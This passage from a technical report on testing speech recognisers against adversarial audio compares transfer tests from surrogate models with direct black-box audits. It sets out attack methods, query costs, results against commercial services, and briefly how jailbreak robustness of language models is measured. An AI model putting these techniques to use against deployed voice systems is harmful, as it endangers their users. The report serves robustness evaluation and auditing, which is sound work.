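where a_b is the target's accuracy under transferred attack and a_w its accuracy under white-box attack. This does use the same target in both terms, but it becomes unstable when the white-box attack nearly always succeeds. If a_b is 60%, γ is 2 when a_w is 20% and 59 when a_w is 1%.

### Calibration with closer surrogates

A constant share may work better when the surrogate is close to the target and the stand-ins resemble each other. Nafez and colleagues' results for four models hardened with their full method allow a rough check of this. The table shows each model's white-box WER as predicted from the average share of the other three, once with audio from the public base model and once with audio from a surrogate trained with the same defence on different speech.

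| Model left out | Predicted from base-model audio | Predicted from trained-surrogate audio | Measured white-box WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Whisper-medium | 73% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Polish wav2vec 2.0 | 53% | 52% | 54.5% |
| Portuguese Whisper-medium | 43% | 59% | 58.3% |
| Portuguese wav2vec 2.0 | 66% | 61% | 61.0% |

Predictions from base-model audio were off by up to 16 points, and those from the trained surrogates by at most 3. Even with a close surrogate, the transfer results added little, because the four ceilings are so similar that guessing each one as the average of the other three would have been off by at most 4.4 points.

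The relation also does not hold for a different defence. Audio from the trained surrogates produced 63% to 71% of the direct effect on these four models, but 83% to 85% on versions trained only on the base model's perturbations. A tester who applied the relation from the four models to those versions would have overestimated their white-box WERs by 11 to 14 points. Surrogates should therefore have the same kind of defence as the target, but an outside evaluator may not know what kind that is.

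The number of stand-ins matters more than the number of recordings, because each model provides only one pair of values for the fit. If the target were drawn at random from the same population as nine stand-ins, its prediction error would have about a one in ten chance of exceeding the largest of theirs. But a closed commercial model is unlikely to be a random draw from the open models a tester can download. It may be larger, be trained on private data or have extra processing around it, so the held-out errors understate the real uncertainty.

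### The evidence for regression estimates

Cox and Bunzel propose regression to estimate the risk from transferred attacks but don't fit a regression model. Their evidence is a decision tree that Klause and Bunzel trained on the similarity and layer counts of pairs of image classifiers.

The tree's accuracy depended heavily on the type of attack. Its mean squared error was 95% to 99% lower than that of always guessing the average for black-box attacks, and 94% to 98% lower for Carlini and Wagner's attacks. For white-box attacks as a whole, its error was 15% to 34% higher than that of guessing the average. It was also 6% to 19% higher for a group containing PGD and a one-step gradient attack. This is a problem for speech testers because most of their transfer tests use PGD or a similar attack.

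Klause and Bunzel tested the tree on a random fifth of the data, so a network in a test pair had probably also appeared in training pairs with other partners. The tree may therefore have learned how vulnerable each network usually was, with the number of layers serving to identify the network. A developer with a new model needs predictions for a network that was absent from the training data. To test whether the tree can make them, the researchers would have to remove every pair containing one network, train the tree on the rest and predict the results for the removed pairs.

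The tree also predicts only the transfer rate, so even an accurate version would save the tester a scoring run without showing how often a direct attack could succeed. This set of networks had little variation in direct vulnerability to predict, since direct attacks succeeded about 87% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

### Ranking candidate models

A developer choosing between two releases may not need the exact ceiling on robustness if transfer attacks can show which release is more robust. The ranking would be correct if the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients were similar for each release. Hardening a model can change that angle, so the method is least reliable for comparing defences.

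The change of ranking in Nafez and colleagues' averages also appears in individual models, such as the Polish Whisper-medium.

| Training | WER, audio from the base model | WER, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model perturbations only | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| Full method | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 44.0% | 57.0% |

The versions' order under transfer attack is the exact reverse of their order under white-box attack. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, is therefore −1, as it is for the Polish wav2vec 2.0 and the Portuguese Whisper-medium. For the Portuguese wav2vec 2.0, two versions tie under transfer and the correlation is 0. The white-box difference between the last two rows of the table is too small to mean much, but the version trained only on base-model perturbations is clearly the weakest under white-box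 attack in all four settings.

The trained surrogates gave a better order, since on average they also identified the versions trained only on base-model perturbations as the weakest.

The ranking of Xie and colleagues' two models also reverses between direct and transferred attacks. In all four settings without a delay, direct attacks did more damage to wav2vec 2.0 than to HuBERT, while transferred attacks did more damage to HuBERT. This is not a fair test of transfer, however, because each target received audio from a different surrogate. A ranking test should send audio from the same surrogates to every candidate, and no candidate should serve as a surrogate.

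Evidence from images is more favourable. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against eight defences on ImageNet and found that models hardened against strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better. This broadly supports ranking candidates, but the paper also found that attack success could depend considerably on whether the surrogate and target were similarly robust. A tester who uses only ordinary surrogates might therefore rank hardened candidates wrongly.

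No one appears to have published a rank correlation between transfer and white-box results across a large set of speech models. The best evidence that a test requiring little compute can rank models comes from text. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 open language models on 300 harmful requests. Six attack methods produced 727 versions of each request, and an attack counted as a success if any version drew a harmful reply. The researchers then checked how well three tests requiring far less compute predicted the result.

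The simplest of the three tests, which sends each request unaltered, ranked models from different families best. Its Spearman correlation with the full set of attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. It took about a second per request, while the full set took almost half an hour. However, its success rate was usually below 5%, even for models that the full set broke much more often, so it was not useful for estimating how vulnerable each model was.

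It also needed at least 50 requests to rank models better than the alternatives did. If a model complies with 2% of unaltered requests, there is a 36% chance that 50 of them will produce no harmful reply, which would make the model look the same as one that never complies. With 300 requests, the chance is about 0.2%.

These results are hard to apply to surrogate testing. Beyer and colleagues ran all three fast tests on the target itself, so a poor match between surrogate and target could not affect the results. In a speech test, the closest equivalent of an unaltered request is ordinary or noisy speech. Performance on such speech was a poor guide to adversarial robustness when Olivier and Raj compared Whisper-small with a Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech.

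The test conditions can also distort a ranking. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends using only inputs that every system under comparison handles correctly before the attack. Its main test for images is an untargeted attack with a small perturbation budget, to reduce successes that come from visible distortion. At the same budget, most targeted attacks succeeded almost 0% of the time, which is too rarely to rank the systems. For speech, the tester could first try several signal-to-noise ratios on open models and choose one at which some attacks succeed and others fail.

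Before relying on a ranking, the tester should check the method on stand-in targets. Three models are too few, because a random order of three is correct one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five. When comparing two releases, the tester should use the same recordings for both and resample speakers to get an interval for the difference between the releases.

### What to report

A result from a transfer test could read: "On 200 recordings from 40 speakers, at 27 dB or quieter, audio from at least one of three surrogates caused a WER above 50% on 20% of recordings. The 95% interval, resampled by speaker, is 13% to 28%. We estimate that at least 13% of similar recordings are vulnerable, and this test sets no upper limit." For others to check such a claim, the report should also include:

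- the target's version, test date and settings, including any filters, and how much its output varied when the tester repeated the same audio
- each surrogate's name and version, its known connection to the target and whether the developer used it to harden the target
- the attack method, number of steps and stopping rule, with the loudness limit and whether it applies to the whole recording or only the altered part
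- the source of the recordings, the number of speakers and any recordings that the tester excluded
- the definition of success and the method of averaging WER
- results for clean audio and for random noise with as many tries as the attack
- the attack's success on each surrogate, its transfer rate from each surrogate to the target and the pooled rate
- the number of submissions and whether the tester changed any audio after receiving the target's output
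- for a calibrated estimate, the stand-in targets, the direct attack used on them and the prediction error for every model left out
- the audio files and the target's transcripts, or access to them for an independent reviewer if publishing them would help attackers

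## Surrogate testing compared with direct black-box auditing

In a direct black-box audit, the tester searches for damaging audio on the target itself, so the results do not depend on how closely a surrogate resembles the target. However, the audit takes many more queries than surrogate testing and can still miss serious weaknesses.

### How a direct audit works

At each step of a direct audit, an optimisation algorithm chooses the next version of the recording based on the target's outputs, because it has no gradient to follow.

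Some targets return a score with the transcript, such as the model's confidence in it. The tester can estimate how the score s changes along a direction u by moving the recording x a small distance h along u, then the same distance the other way, and comparing the two scores:

slope along u ≈ (s(x + hu) − s(x − hu)) / 2h

Each slope takes two queries. To estimate the gradient, the tester measures the slope in n random, mutually perpendicular directions, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds the results. For a recording with d samples, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n/d).

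Three seconds of speech has 48,000 samples. With 1,000 queries, the tester can measure 500 directions and estimate a gradient that has a cosine of about 0.10 with the target's. The surrogate in the earlier three-sample example had a cosine of 0.36. To match that, the tester would need about 6,200 directions, or 12,400 queries, for a single step of the attack. Even a moderately similar surrogate can therefore save thousands of queries. However, the tester can always improve the estimate with more queries, which isn't true of the surrogate's gradient.

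A tester can save queries by searching over fewer variables, such as the loudness of a few dozen frequency bands instead of every sample, but will miss any perturbation outside that smaller set. Coarse scores make the search harder. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, most small changes to the audio will leave the returned score the same. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a speaker recognition service that gave its confidence only as low, normal or high.

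Three of the five commercial recognisers in the study returned only a transcript. In an untargeted audit, the tester can use the word error rate as a rough score, but for a ten-word sentence it moves in steps of 10 percentage points, and many small perturbations don't change it at all.

When testers can see only transcripts, they usually start a targeted audit with audio that already produces the chosen text, such as a clear recording of it. They mix in more of the original recording until the transcript changes. They can locate that point to within a thousandth of the starting range in ten queries by halving the range each time. They then try other small changes and keep those that bring the audio closer to the original without altering the transcript.

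Such a search begins with a success, so the loudness of the final perturbation is a more useful measure than the success rate. Zheng and colleagues tried six transcript-only methods on the five recognisers, with ten recordings for each, and every attempt succeeded. Five of the methods reached average signal-to-noise ratios of only 6.2 to 8.5 dB, so their perturbations had 14% to 24% of the energy of the original audio. The researchers' own method, Occam, reached 14.4 dB, or about 4%. Searching over about 100,000 samples at once works poorly, so Occam divides the samples into groups and improves one group at a time.

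### What the queries cost

The published query counts for speech recognisers are mostly several years old. According to Zheng and colleagues, a 2019 score-based attack on the open recogniser DeepSpeech used about 300,000 queries. Occam used 30,000 queries on four of the commercial services and 10,000 on the fifth. *PhantomSound* (2023) reports about 300 queries and 5 minutes for an untargeted attack, and about 1,500 queries and 25 minutes for a targeted one. It reports that these attacks used 93.1% and 65.5% fewer queries than the best earlier ones, which implies that the earlier attacks needed about 4,300 queries each.

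These figures are for one adversarial recording. At PhantomSound's rate of about one query a second, an untargeted audit of 1,000 recordings would take 300,000 queries and three and a half days. At 30,000 queries per recording, an audit would take 30 million queries and nearly a year, unless the tester ran many searches in parallel. A scoring run on the adversarial, clean and random-noise versions of the same recordings takes 3,000 queries and less than an hour. Where a provider charges by the length of the audio, 30,000 queries with a five-second recording would cost as much as transcribing about 42 hours of speech.

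*Fair ASR* (2026), a study of attacks on text models in which "ASR" means attack success rate, recommends using calls to the target as the main budget when comparing black-box attacks. Every such attack has to call the target, an outsider can count the calls, and providers limit them. Repeated adversarial queries can also lead a provider to suspend an account. The paper recommends reporting calls to the attacker's own models separately. A speech test would therefore report two figures, the number of submissions to the target and the computing time spent on surrogates.

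Outside testers may not get permission to query the target at all. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, reports that major providers had restricted access to their services by early 2025. The team asked two smaller vendors for permission to test, one in June 2025 and the other in January 2026, but did not get it, so they tested public models instead. They expect their results to apply to commercial systems because those probably use similar networks, but they have no measurements to confirm this. Restrictions like these would prevent a scoring run as well as a direct audit.

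### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

A tester can also use queries to train a surrogate, then compute perturbations on it without further queries. The best-known speech example is now six years old. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, hid spoken commands in songs and tested them on commercial recognisers. Their method had four steps:

1. They generated synthetic speech of the commands and varied its speed and background noise.
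2. They submitted these clips to the target and kept those that it recognised with enough confidence. This took about 1,500 queries and gave them roughly 4.6 hours of speech for one target.
3. They added about seven hours of public speech recordings and trained a small recogniser on the combined set.
4. They computed the perturbations using both this recogniser and a more advanced open one that had no connection to the target, then submitted the most promising files.

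The comparison between this method and transfer from open models alone used ten commands on each of five services. This method produced at least one working file for 44 of the 50 command-service pairs, while transfer alone did so for 16. Six of the failures came from one service, which also misrecognised some of the commands in plain synthetic speech, so those failures are weak evidence that the service resisted the attack.

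When Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained the small recogniser on the target's answers to 5,100 queries and left out the advanced open recogniser, only one of four commands worked on the target. The result was also one of four when they used both recognisers without any training on the target's answers. The two tests were very small and used different sets of commands, but they suggest that the target's answers and the advanced recogniser each helped the attack.

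They also checked whether the hidden speech alone could explain the successes. On voice assistants, they compared eight of their adversarial songs with the same songs mixed with ordinary synthetic speech at about the same signal-to-noise ratio. For seven of the commands, the plain mixtures never worked, while the adversarial versions worked on three to nine of ten plays. For the eighth, the plain mixture worked nine times out of ten, compared with five for the adversarial version.

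The 1,500 queries are made once for each target, whereas Occam's 30,000 are made for each recording, so the counts aren't directly comparable. However, *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022) points out that a speech recogniser is harder to imitate than an image classifier because it combines several parts, including pre-processing and a language model. It adds that attacks with such surrogates have used only very common phrases to make the surrogate more reliable. An untargeted test on ordinary speech would need a much broader training set, which would limit the savings in queries.

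### Evidence from the same targets

No published study appears to have run both a plain transfer test and a direct audit on the same closed speech model with the same recordings and loudness limit. The nearest evidence comes from combining the original Devil's Whisper study with a later one by Zheng and colleagues, who reran the Devil's Whisper method alongside their own. Two of the five services they tested were also in the original study.

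| Method | Google's voice-command recogniser | Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from open models alone, 2019 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers, 2019 | 10 of 10, 9.4 dB | 10 of 10, 13.4 dB |
| The same method, rerun for the 2021 paper | 5 of 10, 9.1 dB | 8 of 10, 9.9 dB |
| Direct search using transcripts only, 2021 | 10 of 10, 15.3 dB | 10 of 10, 10.7 dB |

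A tester who used only open models in 2019 would have found almost no targeted weaknesses in either service, yet both were highly vulnerable to an attack that used their answers. The advantage of direct search over the query-trained surrogate is less clear. Direct search's perfect success rate is partly due to its starting point, and on Microsoft's service its perturbations were less than 1 dB quieter than those from the rerun. The two papers also used different commands, and the services may have changed between them.

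All these attacks were targeted. Untargeted attacks transfer more easily, so the gap between a transfer test and a direct audit may be smaller when the tester is looking for any large rise in WER.

Other early tests of transfer to commercial services are harder to interpret. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) used a network that classifies one-second recordings of single words to make 500 adversarial clips. They reported success rates of 10% to 39.6% on six speech recognition platforms. Their examples of success include "yeah" when the target word was "yes" and "alright" when it was "right". A recogniser built for longer speech may often mishear isolated words, but they give no results for the clean clips or for random noise, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the attack.

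Chen and colleagues did not accept the conclusion of Abdullah and colleagues that targeted attacks on speech almost never transfer. In their 2021 survey, they reported that a gradient attack transferred successfully from DeepSpeech to commercial recognisers. They attributed earlier failures to adversarial audio that contained only weak features of the chosen phrase, not to a general property of speech recognisers.

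Newer work suggests that the attack method matters too. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested perturbations designed to protect recorded speech from automatic transcription. Its method, AudioShield, had a high success rate on all four commercial recognisers tested, while each of three earlier methods did well on only some of them.

### What a direct audit can miss

The attacks on DeepSpeech show that a query-based search can badly underestimate a weakness. The 2019 attack produced the chosen text only 35% of the time after 300,000 queries. According to Zheng and colleagues, a later attack with about the same number of queries succeeded 98% of the time, and Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack always succeeded. The later attack had a better search method. An auditor who saw only the 35% result could easily have concluded that DeepSpeech resisted most targeted attacks.

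Providers can make a direct audit harder without making the model more robust. If they stop returning scores, the tester can no longer use them to estimate gradients, but the perturbations that fool the model still exist. A query limit can stop attacks as well as audits, but it only protects against attackers who need many queries and can't get around the limit. An attacker with a good surrogate might need only one query.

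A direct search can also produce fragile audio. Zheng and colleagues smoothed their adversarial recordings by averaging each sample with its immediate neighbours. This cut the success rate of Occam, their direct search, from 100% to 20%. The success rate of audio made on an open recogniser, without querying the target, fell only from 60% to 40%. When they smoothed over three neighbours on each side, Occam's audio always failed, while the surrogate's audio still worked 40% of the time. The surrogate's audio contained more of the spoken command and generally had a lower signal-to-noise ratio, which may explain why smoothing affected it less.

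This fragility matters when a developer reuses old test files. If a new release smooths its input and all the files from the last direct audit stop working, the developer might conclude that the update fixed the weakness. But a new search run with the smoothing in place could find it again. The developer can use old files to check whether a known failure remains, but must run a new attack to test a new defence.

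Commercial services also change without notice. Some of the Devil's Whisper files worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. Plain mixtures of songs and spoken commands also failed on seven of eight tries, so Chen, Yuan and colleagues suspected that Siri had begun to ignore speech with background music. Zheng and colleagues reran an earlier attack on speaker recognition, and it succeeded on only 4 of 800 attempts. They thought an upgrade was probably the reason.

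An update to the model during an audit can disrupt the search, because answers from the old version may mislead the algorithm about the new one. A developer can prevent this by freezing the version under test. An outside auditor can resubmit a fixed set of clean and adversarial recordings every few hours and treat a sudden change in the transcripts as a sign of an update.

### The approaches side by side

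Chen and colleagues divide a typical speech system into the path through the air, the microphone, pre-processing such as noise removal, and the models that turn sound into text and act on it. Submitting files to an online service skips the air and the microphone, in both surrogate testing and direct auditing. The query counts in the table are for 1,000 recordings.

| | Scoring run with open surrogates | Surrogate trained on the target's answers | Direct black-box audit |
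|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Transcripts of finished files | Transcripts, preferably with scores | Repeated access to transcripts or scores |
| Queries | 2,000, or 3,000 with a noise control | About 1,500 more than a scoring run in the best-known case, probably many more for varied speech | From about 300,000 to 30 million at published rates |
| Tester's computation | Gradients on every surrogate | Training, then gradients | Usually little, since the target does most of the work |
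| Codecs, noise suppression and filters | The score includes their effect, but the attack allows for them only if the tester adds them to the surrogate | The surrogate may learn part of their effect | The search adapts to everything between the input and the output |
| Repeatability | High: the same files can go to every release | Moderate: the training answers become outdated | Low for the search if the service changes, high for replaying the final files |
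| Meaning of a success | An attacker with no feedback could cause this failure | An attacker who could make the training queries could cause it | An attacker with the same number of queries could cause it |
| Meaning of a failure | The target is robust, the surrogates are unsuitable or the attack is weak | The same, or the surrogate is a poor copy | The target is robust, the budget is too small or the search method is weak |

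Like a transfer test, the other two approaches give only a lower bound on the target's vulnerability.

### A plan with a fixed query budget

A scoring run takes few queries, so a tester can do one first and use the remaining queries to audit a sample directly. For example, a tester might have 30,000 queries, three surrogates and 200 recordings that the target transcribes correctly. A WER above 50% would be a suitable criterion for failure.

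1. **Prepare the files before contacting the target.** The tester makes one adversarial version of each recording on each surrogate and a fourth on all three together, then freezes them. They also make four random-noise versions at the same loudness.
2. **Do the scoring run.** The 800 adversarial files, the 800 noise files and four submissions of each clean recording take 2,400 queries. The tester records the result before going further, since it is the only one that applies to an attacker with no feedback.
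3. **Choose recordings for the direct audit at random.** If the surrogates' audio made the target fail on 40 recordings, 160 remain. The tester draws 40 of these.
4. **Search on the target.** Each search starts from the most damaging surrogate file for that recording and has 300 queries. The tester can try directions from the surrogates' gradients before random ones. Another 300 queries per recording go to fresh random noise, so that noise has as many attempts as the search. This takes 24,000 queries.
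5. **Confirm the failures.** The remaining 3,600 queries are for replaying successful files, checking whether the service has changed and repeating requests that return an error.

The random draw in step 3 lets the tester estimate the result for the recordings they didn't search. If the direct search succeeds on 16 of the 40, or 40%, it would probably succeed on about 64 of the 160. Adding the 40 recordings that the surrogates had already broken gives 104 of 200, or 52%, compared with 20% from the scoring run alone. Because the sample is only 40, the 95% interval is about 41% to 64%, and it is wider if recordings from the same speaker give similar results. The estimate covers only this combination of attacks, and a better search could raise it.

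The tester could instead use the direct queries on the recordings whose transcripts already contained some errors. That would probably find more failures, which is useful to a developer who wants examples to fix. But those recordings are easier to attack than the rest, so the tester couldn't use the attack's success rate on them to estimate the total.

The noise control matters more here than in a scoring run, because noise that causes a failure only once in 1,000 attempts will still cause at least one failure on about 26% of recordings within 300 attempts.

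The tester should also decide in advance how to count missing output. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, the commercial services sometimes returned an empty transcript or "NA". This could be a successful attack, since the user gets no transcript, or a connection fault. Resubmitting the attack file and its clean version would usually show which.

If the direct search finds many failures that the surrogates missed, the surrogates were poor substitutes for this target, and the developer should look for better ones before the next release. If both methods find few failures, the developer should be more confident in the target, but only a white-box test can check whether the direct search was too weak.

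### Deeper access and legal requirements

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. With access to the weights and gradients, they can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to look for hidden problems. The paper also recommends giving auditors information about how the developer built and tested the model.

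The DeepSpeech results support their point about stronger attacks. Wong and Shen's muting snippets also support it, because they worked only on the model whose gradients were used to make them.

Developers may refuse such access because someone could steal the weights, or because an auditor might learn trade secrets or see private recordings from the training data. As a compromise, the auditor can write the attack code and the developer can run it on its own machines, returning only the adversarial audio and the transcripts. The auditor can then check that the developer used the right model by submitting the returned audio through the product's ordinary interface. If the product gives consistent output, matching transcripts on a large set of adversarial recordings would be good evidence that the developer attacked the same model.

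Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Whether a speech recogniser counts as high-risk depends on its use. The Act's list includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, for example, but not ordinary dictation. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular attack, a query budget or a maximum WER, so a developer who relies on surrogate tests has to justify that choice in the system's technical documentation.
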